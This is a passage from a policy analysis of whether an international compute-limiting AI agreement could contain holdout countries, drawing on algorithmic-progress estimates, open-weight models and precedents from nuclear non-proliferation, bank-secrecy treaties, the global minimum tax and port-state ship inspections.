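The figures in the bottom right of the table are hard to believe, which is a reason not to extend the high rates over many years. Ho has the same doubt about high rates in the past. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold efficiency gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, but the two designs don't look that different.

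The data are also poor, because companies often keep their training compute secret and may prepare models for the tests researchers use to compare them. Still, threefold a year looks more like a cautious estimate than a central one.

### Would progress continue if members stopped publishing?

All these rates come from a period in which leading companies published some of their research, sold access to their models and lost staff to competitors. A strict coalition would end much of that.

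Ho describes three ways for a company with little compute to keep up. It can make its own discoveries, copy the leaders' discoveries, or train on the output of the leaders' models, loosely called distillation. Copying can be quick. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, several competitors followed within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months. Distillation can cut the compute needed several-fold. But Ho doubts that all three together make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, and copying and distillation both depend on having a leader to follow.

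A holdout with few chips would find it harder to discover algorithmic advances on its own. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest article for Epoch AI by University of Chicago researchers, found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Some advances also do little for small runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the hypothetical example of a method that reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2 at 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 1,000 at 10^25. A team that could only run the small test might drop the method.

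*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that a decade of algorithmic progress may have made training runs of 10^16 FLOP only 20 times more compute-efficient, a gain of about 1.35-fold a year. That estimate doesn't apply directly to a holdout with 1,000 chips, which can do far larger runs. The paper's results for large runs are extrapolations, because its experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP.

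There are also reasons to expect progress to continue. Members could not withdraw papers they had already published, and a holdout might need a year or two just to apply what was in them. Improving data may take less compute than developing new architectures. Scher and Thiergart expect that AI systems may take over research on algorithms relatively early, in which case a holdout could use its chips to run AI systems that do the work of some of the researchers it lacks.

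A single discovery can also reduce the compute needed without warning. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate. The possibility of such discoveries is one reason the draft restricts research as well as training.

Progress outside the agreement would probably slow once a holdout had used up what the members left behind. But four years of progress at even twofold a year would let the 1,000 chips do a run equivalent to 10^26 FLOP in about six months. Slower progress would give the coalition more time, but the rate would have to fall a long way to eliminate the problem.

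### Do the chips wear out first?

Chips break with use, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team expects a holdout's stock to shrink once members stop selling it replacements. The team doesn't give a failure rate, but if 10% of the chips failed each year, 656 of the original 1,000 would be left after four years, and the 36-day run would take 54 days. Two thirds of the chips would have to fail every year to cancel a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. Smuggled chips could replace some of the losses.

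Chips also become obsolete quickly. According to The Decoder, by January 2026 the H100 brought in less than 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue, and a newer chip, the B300, brought in most of it. This matters a lot to a host that rents out computing power, because its customers can find it cheaper elsewhere. It matters less to a government that wants to reach a particular capability and doesn't mind the electricity bill, since an old H100 still performs as many operations as it did when new.

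### Starting from a released model

A holdout can download an open-weight model and modify it instead of starting from nothing. One such model is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot introduced in July 2026, as Krywko (2026) describes in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot then showed how much more a developer can get from a finished model. According to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, the Kimi K3.1 Pro that Moonshot unveiled in October is K3 with further post-training. It scored highest among open-weight models.

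MIRI's draft lets people keep using old models because nobody can recall published weights. A holdout post-training one of these models on 1,000 H100s would reach the draft's post-training limit in about three days and could then continue training past it.

Running a model this large takes a fair number of chips too. K3.1 Pro's 3 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill the memory of 38 H100s. A 16-chip cluster could not hold them, and 1,000 chips could hold at most 26 copies. But in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less, according to its overview *Open-weight models*.

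A holdout can also use a released model as a teacher for distillation, and the coalition can't cut off access to it. But the student rarely surpasses the teacher, so a holdout that wanted to go beyond the best published model would still have to run its own experiments and training.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

A FLOP threshold is most useful when a model's abilities depend mainly on the size of its pre-training, the first, general training run. Those abilities now depend more on what comes afterwards. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

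Much of this post-training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever worked. Ho lists an estimate that the early reasoning models, which relied on this technique, brought a roughly tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics tests. Most estimates of algorithmic progress capture little of the gain from post-training, because companies publish little about the compute they use for it.

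Reinforcement learning also makes the FLOP harder to count. MIRI's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning, but the model's attempts at the tasks are inference, or ordinary use of the model. A developer could run them on separate chips and leave them out of its total. Something similar already happens with distillation, where Ho notes that the usual count for the small model includes only its own training, not the larger model that produced the data. Two governments could therefore honestly report very different totals for the same project.

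This matters less for a holdout, because the upper limit that the coalition estimates from outside covers pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference alike.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that using more compute for inference can also improve a model's output. A holdout could therefore download a model and, without training anything, let it work longer on each problem or run many copies at once. MIRI accepts in its draft that its thresholds would not be enough once someone had trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, or could automate much of AI research. Governments would then have to control inference too, with more invasive checks. MIRI wrote in late 2025 that it expected the training limits to be sufficient if governments adopted them soon.

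### How long a halt would last

MIRI's draft also estimated how much time a halt would gain. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would likely catch up in a couple of years. Both estimates are for reaching the frontier of late 2025, and MIRI says it is unclear how much longer it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

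The gap between open-weight and closed models gives a rough check on the first estimate, because the best open-weight model is Chinese and the best closed ones are American. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap on December 3, 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that the best publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

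Other measurements give longer gaps. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average gap of four months in the first months of 2026, and in October Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten on tests with secret ones, so some of the apparent closeness may come from training on familiar questions. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

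Six months therefore still looks reasonable for an American halt, although anything from three to ten months would fit these measurements. The gap might also change once the halt began. Chinese companies would have no new American models to learn from, but the American models they were trying to match would no longer be improving.

The leading open models come from the two countries that would have stopped, so the open-weight gap is little help in estimating the delay from a joint halt. The training-time formula gives a better estimate. If progress is threefold per year, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP would need 1.1 × 10^25 after two years, which about 3,600 H100s could do in 90 days. At tenfold per year, about 320 would be enough. Mistral's cluster in France is already well above both numbers and would have capacity left over for experiments. A delay of a couple of years is therefore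 plausible for a country that has to build up its chips and expertise, but probably too long for one that already has a large cluster and a company that knows how to use it. If members had stopped at 10^27 instead, the holdout would need ten times as many chips.

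## How did the nuclear treaty deal with countries that never joined?

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* models its chip agreement on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has had holdouts since it came into force in 1970. Under the treaty, the five countries that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but must pursue disarmament talks. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their compliance. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology.

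Nearly every country has joined the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and neither did South Sudan, which became independent in 2011 and has no nuclear programme. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003. France and China held out until 1992. South Africa built six bombs as a non-member, then dismantled them and joined in 1991.

### How the outsiders got the bomb

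A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, known as fissile material. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant separates it from the used fuel. Centrifuges enrich uranium by concentrating the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The dates in the table are approximate, especially for Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

| Country | Main source of the technology | Start | First bomb | Time taken |
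|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | A French reactor and reprocessing plant | 1957 | About 1967, with no announced test | 10 years |
| India | A Canadian reactor with American heavy water | 1956 | Test in 1974 | 18 years |
| Pakistan | Centrifuge designs taken from a European company, and Chinese help | 1972 | Mid-1980s, tested in 1998 | 12 to 15 years |
| North Korea | A reactor based on a published British design | 1980 | Test in 2006 | 26 years |

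None of the four built its programme from scratch. Pakistan's case is the best documented example of theft. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual-use export controls* describes how Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a subcontractor of the European enrichment consortium URENCO, passed its centrifuge technology to Pakistan. He then ran Pakistan's enrichment programme and bought parts through an illicit network. The network later began to sell as well, and its dealings involved Iran, North Korea and Libya. Most of this became public only in 2003, after a shipment of centrifuge parts was seized on its way to Libya. Pakistan, which was outside the treaty, had become a source of supply for two treaty members, Iran and Libya.

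North Korea did most of the work toward a bomb while it was a member of the treaty. In 1992 inspectors found that its account of its plutonium was inconsistent. The treaty lets a country leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993, then suspended it a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it declared that it had only that one day of notice left to serve. It tested a bomb less than four years later. Treaty members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was legally valid.

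The UN Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test and tightened them repeatedly. The resolutions now prohibit anyone from supplying the country with any item on the nuclear suppliers' control lists. North Korea nevertheless carried out five more tests by 2017, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. A compute agreement would have a similar problem with members that leave, since a country could import chips as a member and keep them afterwards.

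### Inspecting a whole country or a single reactor

The IAEA's checks, called safeguards, come in two main forms. The treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept full-scope safeguards, which the IAEA defines as applying to all nuclear material in all of a country's peaceful activities. The equivalent for chips is territorial coverage.

Item-specific safeguards are closer to origin-based coverage. They apply only to the material, equipment and facilities that an agreement lists, so a country can accept them for an imported reactor without joining the treaty or opening anything else to inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan have such agreements. The rules come from INFCIRC/66, an IAEA document from the 1960s reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

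These rules also cover what the supplied items produce. If a non-member loads its own uranium into an imported reactor that is under safeguards, the plutonium that forms in the fuel comes under safeguards too. If the country then uses that plutonium as fuel in a reactor it built itself, the new plutonium made from it also comes under safeguards.

Mixing safeguarded fuel with other fuel gives a country only a limited way to avoid inspection. If safeguarded material supplies 20% of the fissionable isotopes in a home-built reactor, safeguards apply to 20% of the plutonium it produces. At 30% or more, they apply to all of the plutonium. A country can't send safeguarded material abroad until the IAEA is satisfied that acceptable safeguards will apply there, unless the material is going back to its original supplier or qualifies for a small exemption. But safeguards can lapse if the underlying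 agreement expires.

Suppliers also keep some control through consent rights. Under the suppliers' guidelines, a buyer must promise to get the exporting government's permission before passing on the most sensitive items, such as enrichment equipment or weapons-usable material. The next buyer must give the same assurances as the first.

The American agreement with India shows how far these rights can extend. According to *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, a June 2012 Congressional Research Service report, India may reprocess American fuel, and fuel irradiated in American-supplied reactors, only in a new plant dedicated to safeguarded material. A further arrangement in 2010 covered two such plants and let US officials inspect their physical security. Any additional plant would need a new arrangement, which the US government would have to submit to Congress. American law also requires a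 detailed system to account for technology transfers, including those between Indian organisations. By 2012 India had given assurances about these transfers for several state-owned bodies but not for private companies.

An equivalent rule for AI would cover models trained on supplied chips, and perhaps models distilled from those models. It would be much harder to enforce because someone can copy a model's weights without removing the original, whereas plutonium leaves a building in containers that inspectors can seal and count.

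A more basic limit of item-specific safeguards is that inspectors learn nothing from them about the rest of the country. For 2024 the IAEA concluded that the safeguarded items in India, Israel and Pakistan had remained in peaceful activities. All three countries have nuclear arsenals, which they built with material and facilities that no agreement listed. A holdout could likewise let inspectors monitor its imported chips and do the forbidden training on chips it had made itself.

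### How suppliers organised after India's test

The treaty also restricts members' trade with outsiders. Article III.2 forbids members to export nuclear material, or equipment designed to process it, to a country without recognised nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply to the material involved. The treaty doesn't define that equipment, so fifteen supplier countries met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to draw up a list. Their group became known as the Zangger Committee, after its Swiss chairman. *Export Controls* (2026), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reprints the histories of the committee and its successor.

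In May 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device, using plutonium from the Canadian reactor. India had broken no treaty obligation, since it had never joined. The following year Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and West Germany met in London and formed what is now the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). France, an important exporter, still refused to sign the treaty but could join a separate group for suppliers. A similar group might include chip-making countries that refuse to sign a compute monitoring agreement.

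The Nuclear Suppliers Group published its first guidelines in 1978 and then did little until 1991. For most of that time, a country outside the treaty could buy a reactor from abroad by accepting safeguards on that reactor alone, while a treaty member had to open all its nuclear activities to inspectors. Countries outside the treaty therefore got easier terms, at least if they could find a willing seller.

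Two developments led the suppliers to change their export rules. In 1990 a committee at the treaty's review conference recommended that exporters require full-scope safeguards of every buyer except the recognised nuclear-weapon states. In 1991 the IAEA uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, a treaty member. The existing rules had failed because Iraq could buy ordinary industrial equipment that was not on any control list and use it to make controlled parts.

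In Warsaw in 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group made full-scope safeguards a condition for significant new nuclear exports to any country the treaty doesn't recognise as a nuclear-weapon state. It also adopted a second control list, for goods with both nuclear and industrial uses. In 2004, after A. Q. Khan's smuggling network came to light, the group added a "catch-all" rule that lets governments block unlisted goods if the buyer may want them for a weapons programme.

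The guidelines are voluntary, and each government applies them through its own laws and export licensing decisions. The group reports that its members have rarely refused a treaty member anything on the lists, and that almost all refusals have concerned countries with nuclear programmes that inspectors could not see. The pressure fell mainly on the holdouts, as intended, but the suppliers did not agree on the full-scope rule until 18 years after India's test.

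### Why the suppliers exempted India

The 1992 rule shut India out of most new nuclear trade. India still did not join the treaty, and in 1998 it tested nuclear weapons again. In July 2005 President George W. Bush promised to seek full civil nuclear cooperation with India. Congress changed American law to allow this, and the United States pressed the other suppliers to exempt India from the rule.

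On September 6, 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to let suppliers sell nuclear goods to India for use in safeguarded civilian facilities. *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) mentions India's energy needs and lists what India had undertaken to do in exchange. India would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and place the civilian ones under safeguards. It would also follow the group's export guidelines, refrain from selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it, and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. India did not have to sign the treaty, give up its weapons or open its military sites.

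The waiver doesn't specify what would happen if India tested another bomb, except that any supplier could call for a meeting. The Indian government welcomed it as a "clean waiver" in a statement published by the Embassy of India.

France signed a nuclear agreement with India 24 days after the waiver, and Russia followed in December. The French company Areva supplied 300 tonnes of uranium. American companies had not begun trading by June 2012, partly because an Indian law made reactor suppliers liable for accidents. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the waiver had left nuclear trade with India almost entirely to individual governments.

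Supporters of the waiver can point to the inspections. India's separation plan put 14 of its 22 power reactors, counting those under construction, under safeguards. India also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and access, although India's version covers only civilian facilities. Its promise to follow the export guidelines was valuable too, because Khan had sold nuclear technology from Pakistan.

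Critics think the suppliers rewarded India for staying out. Other countries had renounced nuclear weapons to get this trade, and India got it while keeping its arsenal. Eight of India's power reactors remained closed to inspectors, and imported fuel for the other fourteen left more of India's own uranium for military use. *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*, an opinion article in Pakistan's The News International, says the United States "arm-twisted" other governments into agreeing.

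Which side seems right depends on what would have happened without the waiver. Three decades of restrictions had not brought India into the treaty, so a few more years would probably have left those reactors uninspected. The damage to the rule's credibility is harder to measure. Pakistan and Israel haven't received the same exemption, which suggests that India got it because of its large market and American backing, and not just by waiting. That would be worrying for a chip agreement, since a holdout with a large market for chips would have the best chance of an exemption and could also do the most AI training.

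### The suppliers' group in 2026

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has grown from seven governments to 48, according to its 2026 slides, and it still decides by consensus. India has sought membership since 2016. According to the Indian think tank CAPSS (2026), China and some European countries oppose its bid, partly because India has not joined the treaty. In June 2026 Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to Indian membership (India Gazette, *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*), but India was still not a member.

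The need for consensus has also made the control lists harder to update. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI reported in June 2026 that Russia was vetoing new items in the NSG and two similar groups. The United States had also become less interested in multilateral export controls. SIPRI notes that the groups continue to function and that proposals to replace them have gained little support.

In May 2026, the group's chair gave a more positive account in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (Tropepi, 2026), reporting that the group had agreed on changes to its lists in 2023, 2024 and 2025. But the only 2025 change that the group's slides describe is an adjustment to an existing entry, on machines called turboexpanders. The group can apparently still maintain its lists, even if adding new technologies has become difficult. AI chip specifications change every year or two, so a consensus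 rule could quickly leave a control list for them out of date.

The treaty's review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed document for the third time in a row, mainly because of a dispute between Iran and the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Iran is a member of the treaty, but in November it was still refusing to let inspectors into one of its enrichment plants, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

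### How much the treaty achieved

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there would be 15 to 20 nuclear powers by 1975 (U.S. Department of Energy, 2021). There are nine today. The treaty is only partly responsible, because American security guarantees also gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build their own bombs, and many other countries may never have wanted one. Even so, having to hide equipment, buy it illegally or develop it at home made a bomb slower and more expensive to build.

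Inspections improved mostly after failures. Baker (2023) found in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the older full-scope system repeatedly missed secret facilities because its designers had concentrated on declared ones. In every such case the weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb, though Iraq came close. The stronger system, which adds an Additional Protocol, has had no known major failure. It still depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret sites.

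Membership alone does not guarantee this level of inspection. For 2024, the IAEA could confirm for 92 countries only that declared material remained in peaceful use. In 61 of them it was still assessing whether there was any undeclared material, and the other 31 had no Additional Protocol in force. Three more treaty members had not brought their basic safeguards agreements into force. Similarly, many countries could sign a compute agreement, but far fewer might give inspectors enough access to rule out a secret data centre.

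Nuclear inspectors checked single reactors before they checked whole countries, and Baker found that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems replaced a weaker one. Baker therefore recommends building an incomplete system for AI early, with powers that governments can extend quickly when they have the will. Nuclear inspectors had decades to expand their access, partly because the countries that built bombs outside the treaty took ten years or more to build their first ones. If an agreement froze frontier AI development, a holdout that already had a large AI cluster might catch up in less than two years.

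The consequences of failure may also be worse with AI. Each additional nuclear arsenal makes war more dangerous, but a government still has to decide to use it, and the threat of retaliation has so far discouraged that. The world has lived with four armed outsiders for decades. But threats of retaliation would do little to prevent an accident with an AI system that its developers couldn't control. If one such accident could be a global catastrophe, the nuclear treaty's record of four failures would be unacceptable for AI.

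Baker notes that countries outside an AI agreement would have to be cautious, far behind, deterred or blocked in some other way. The countries that built nuclear weapons outside the nuclear treaty were mostly deterred or cautious once they had them. A compute agreement would have to rely more on keeping holdouts behind, and how well that works depends on the chips.

### Chips compared with fissile material

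AI chip exports are easier to control than nuclear exports in one respect, because fewer companies are involved. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the dual-use goods on the NSG's list, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI chip supply chain. A few governments could therefore cut off a holdout's chip supply, whereas nuclear exporters had to get dozens of countries to cooperate. But a chip agreement could fail if just one of those few governments refused to take part.

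The comparison is less clear for detection. A large AI data centre is easier to find than a centrifuge plant, because the plant uses far less electricity and can fit inside an ordinary industrial building. But nuclear work leaves physical traces. Inspectors can find particles of enriched uranium by wiping surfaces, and an international network of about 300 stations monitors for test explosions and samples the air. A finished training run leaves no such traces, and the chips look the same whatever they have computed.

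Nuclear inspectors also have the tools to follow individual items. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, collected nearly 1,000 samples, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Seals and cameras would work for chips too, but inspectors can't use them to check what the chips are running, so Baker counts privacy-preserving methods for checking AI hardware among the most important preparations for a treaty.

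The dangerous amount is also more stable for nuclear material than for chips. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, and that figure has hardly changed in decades because it depends on physics. The number of chips needed for a dangerous training run keeps falling as algorithms improve.

An embargo can stop a country from adding to its plutonium stockpile, but the plutonium it already has will last, because plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years. A holdout's chips, by contrast, wear out, which helps the coalition, but they probably do not wear out fast enough to offset algorithmic progress.

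## What happened when money and ships could move to laxer countries?

Companies do most frontier AI training, and unlike the governments that run nuclear weapons programmes, they can choose which country to work in. Owners of merchant ships and people with money to hide have had a similar choice for decades, and governments have tried several ways to reduce the benefits of choosing laxer countries.

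### How depositors avoided the bank treaties

If a French resident keeps savings in a French bank, the bank automatically reports the interest to the tax office. For a long time, Swiss banks reported nothing, so the French government had to rely on savers to declare their interest honestly. Switzerland and other tax havens attracted a lot of foreign money this way.

Governments can find money their taxpayers hold abroad by exchanging bank information. Under exchange on request, the French tax office asks the Swiss authorities about the accounts of a taxpayer it already suspects. Under automatic exchange, Swiss banks report the accounts of all their French customers every year, whether or not anyone suspects them.

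In April 2009 the G20 group of large economies declared that the era of bank secrecy was over and threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to exchange information on request. Within five days all the havens had promised to comply, and by the end of the year they had signed more than 300 treaties.

*The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) examined where the money went. It used confidential quarterly figures from the Bank for International Settlements for 13 havens, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, from late 2003 to mid-2011. The figures showed, for example, how much French residents kept in Swiss banks before and after France and Switzerland signed a treaty. The main analysis covered 1,285 pairs of one haven and one ordinary country. It compared pairs that had signed a treaty with pairs that had not over the same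 period, so that the financial crisis would not distort the result.

When a country signed a treaty with a tax haven, its residents' deposits there fell by about 11%. Some of the deposits belonged to companies that had no reason to fear the treaties, so if tax evaders owned half of the money, they withdrew about 22% of theirs. But they didn't bring most of it home. Total deposits in the havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011, and each treaty a country signed increased its residents' deposits by about 1.2% in every haven that still had no treaty with it. Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the required standard and its deposits fell by 15%, while Cyprus signed two and its deposits rose by 60%.

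After France and Switzerland changed their treaty in 2009, one of the richest people in France was recorded discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts, worth $160 million, with a wealth manager. The manager suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France. The money returned to France only after newspapers reported on the recordings.

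The treaties probably did cause the shift, rather than some other reason for the havens that signed many of them to lose business. Johannesen and Zucman tested this by looking at deposits that banks place with one another, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, and found that treaties had no effect on them. The 11% figure may be too low, because the statistics count a French saver's account as Panamanian if it is held through a Panamanian shell company. A separate analysis suggests that the owners of such accounts reacted more strongly. Swiss data gave no sign that people left their money where it was and started paying tax on it. EU residents declared only 10% to 20% of the interest they earned in Switzerland, and that share grew no faster among residents of countries that had signed a treaty with it.

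The treaties were weak partly because a tax office had to suspect someone before it could request information about them. The United States made only 894 requests between 2006 and 2010 under more than 80 treaties, although one Swiss bank had admitted having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Havens could also meet the target of 12 treaties by signing with each other. Almost a third of the treaties they signed in 2009 were with other havens, which helped nobody collect tax. A compute agreement could have the same flaw if it cleared countries for signing a certain number of inspection agreements, since a host country could sign them with countries that have no AI developers.

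Johannesen and Zucman recommend one comprehensive agreement instead of many separate treaties. The timing of depositors' withdrawals is another reason to avoid a gradual approach. Treaties usually took three to five quarters to enter into force, and most of the withdrawals came at least two quarters after signature. Depositors could therefore move their money before countries exchanged any information. AI developers would have a similar chance to move if a compute agreement took a year to enter into force.

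### Automatic reporting and the United States

In 2014, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a stricter system called the Common Reporting Standard. Banks identify their foreign customers, including the people behind many shell companies, and report those customers' balances and income to the bank's government every year. That government then passes the information to each customer's home country. Exchanges began in 2017, and more than 100 countries and territories now take part, including Switzerland, Singapore, Hong Kong and the Cayman Islands.

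The new standard seems to have worked better, although some money moved again. *Cross-border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) found that it reduced foreigners' deposits in havens by a little over a tenth, but also found signs that deposits had moved to the United States, which had not joined. The EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, estimated in its *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* that offshore tax evasion by individuals had fallen to about a third of its earlier level within ten years. The amount of wealth in havens had not fallen relative to the world economy. People apparently kept much of their money offshore but started declaring it.

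The United States stays outside because it has its own system and gives its partners less information than it gets from them. For example, it does not generally tell them the balances of their residents' American accounts. Foreigners who want secrecy can therefore keep their money in one of the world's largest financial centres, with a stable currency and reliable courts. The pressure that worked on Guernsey is of little use against such a large holdout.

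### Making foreign banks report

The American system comes from the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010. It applies to banks worldwide, including those in countries that have never agreed to exchange any information. A foreign bank has to find its American customers and report their accounts. If it refuses, anyone in the United States who pays it dividends, interest or certain other income must withhold 30% and send it to the US tax authority.

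A foreign bank that earns $100 million a year from American shares and bonds would lose $30 million of that by refusing to report, probably much more than it earns from a few secretive American customers. The US government doesn't need to inspect the bank or prove that any of those customers evaded tax, because American institutions handle the money before it reaches the bank.

Some banks could not comply with FATCA without breaking secrecy laws at home, so their governments had a reason to negotiate. More than 100 governments have made agreements with the United States that let their banks report. A bank with no American investments can ignore FATCA, but few large banks want to go without them. A small country could not easily copy the method, since foreign banks would probably sell its shares and bonds.

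### Collecting the tax that an outsider leaves

Companies can also move profits to countries with low taxes. The global minimum tax is meant to discourage this by making large multinational groups pay at least 15% in each country where they operate, as Crowe's *OECD Pillar 2 Side-by-Side Package* explains. The tax's designers expected some countries to stay out, so if one government doesn't collect the money, the next in line can.

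Suppose a group earns $100 million in a haven that taxes it at 5%. Leaving aside some deductions for local staff and buildings, another $10 million is due. The haven can collect this through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the country where the parent company is based can collect the money under the income inclusion rule. If that country hasn't adopted the system either, the undertaxed profits rule lets other members where the group operates divide the money in proportion to the group's employees and physical assets in each.

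A haven that stays outside therefore can't keep a multinational's tax bill low, and only lets other governments collect the revenue. Bermuda, which used to have no corporate income tax, introduced one at 15% for large multinationals in 2025. The rule is close to what is needed under the coalition models, because it removes most of the benefit of staying outside and members gain revenue by enforcing it.

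The United States, home to many of the largest multinationals, had the most to lose. The Trump administration rejected the system in January 2025, and Congress then considered extra taxes on investors from countries that applied the undertaxed profits rule to American companies. In June the G7 countries agreed to exempt groups with an American parent, and Congress dropped the proposed taxes.

The wider group of countries behind the minimum tax adopted the exemption on January 5, 2026. RSM, an accounting network, counts 147 members that agreed to it. The official reason was that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Other countries with similar tax systems can apply, but only the United States qualified at the start. According to Grant Thornton, the exemption removes charges that would otherwise apply solely because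 the parent company's country had not adopted the rules. Those charges were the system's way of dealing with holdouts.

American groups still have to pay the domestic top-up taxes of the countries where they earn their profits, and the old rules cover them for 2024 and 2025, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes. In the example, an American group would still owe the $10 million if the haven had its own top-up tax, but without that tax no other member could collect the money. This would give the haven a reason to repeal its tax, or never introduce one, to attract American companies.

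The United States' own minimum tax on foreign profits makes the exemption easier to defend. But that tax applies to a company's combined foreign profits, so high taxes in one country can offset very low taxes in another. The 15% minimum applies country by country to prevent this.

India also won an exemption from the nuclear suppliers' rules without joining the treaty, helped by its large market and American support. In the tax dispute, the United States had a large market too, and it could threaten to retaliate. A compute agreement among middle powers should expect the same kind of pressure if it penalises American companies while the United States is outside. Giving in would weaken it more than it weakened the tax coalition, which lost some revenue but could still tax other countries' companies. A compute coalition that exempted the United States would leave out about three quarters of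 the world's frontier AI compute, on MUFG's figures.

### Ships that register in another country

Every merchant ship has a flag state, the country that registers it, inspects it and enforces safety and labour rules on board. An open registry accepts ships whose owners have little or no connection to the country. The owners pay low fees and taxes and can hire crews from anywhere, and the country earns registration fees. Shipowners can also look for a country that enforces the rules loosely, much as an AI developer might look for a compute haven.

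ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* puts the ten largest open registries at 55% of the world fleet. At the start of 2026, ships under the flags of Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands could carry 1.1 billion tons, about 45% of the world total, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). Greek companies own more carrying capacity than those of any other country, but ISL counts only 789 ships under the Greek flag.

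Port countries can limit this problem, because a ship has to load and unload somewhere, and the country it visits can inspect it wherever it is registered. In 1982 fourteen European countries agreed to coordinate their inspections of visiting foreign ships under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, or Paris MoU. It now has 27 member maritime authorities, from Canada and most of coastal Europe. Similar agreements cover other regions.

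### What happens when a ship enters port

The inspectors first decide which ships to visit. The Centre for International Law's *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (2019) reprints a version of the rules in which every ship gets points for risk. An oil tanker gets two points for its type, one more if it is over 12 years old, and two more if its flag has one of the worst records. Five points make it a high-risk ship, and inspectors must examine it if they have not done so for six months. A low-risk ship can go up to three years between routine inspections. A shipowner who chooses a flag with a poor record can therefore expect more inspections and delays.

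For most ships, the inspector first checks certificates and walks through the bridge, crew's quarters, decks and engine room. Missing papers or signs of poor maintenance lead to a more detailed inspection. High-risk ships get a full inspection from the start, covering everything from fire safety to working conditions.

A shipowner might try to avoid a safety convention by registering in a country that never ratified it. The Paris agreement requires its members to give the ships of such countries "no more favourable treatment". If a ship lacks the convention's certificates because its flag state hasn't ratified it, the ship automatically gets a more detailed inspection. The inspector can consider other documents, but the ship has to be about as safe as the convention requires. The director of the Isle of Man's ship registry told SuperyachtNews that this principle is "the absolute building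 block to safe shipping around the world". The port state doesn't need the flag state's consent, because it is applying a convention it has ratified to a ship in its own port.

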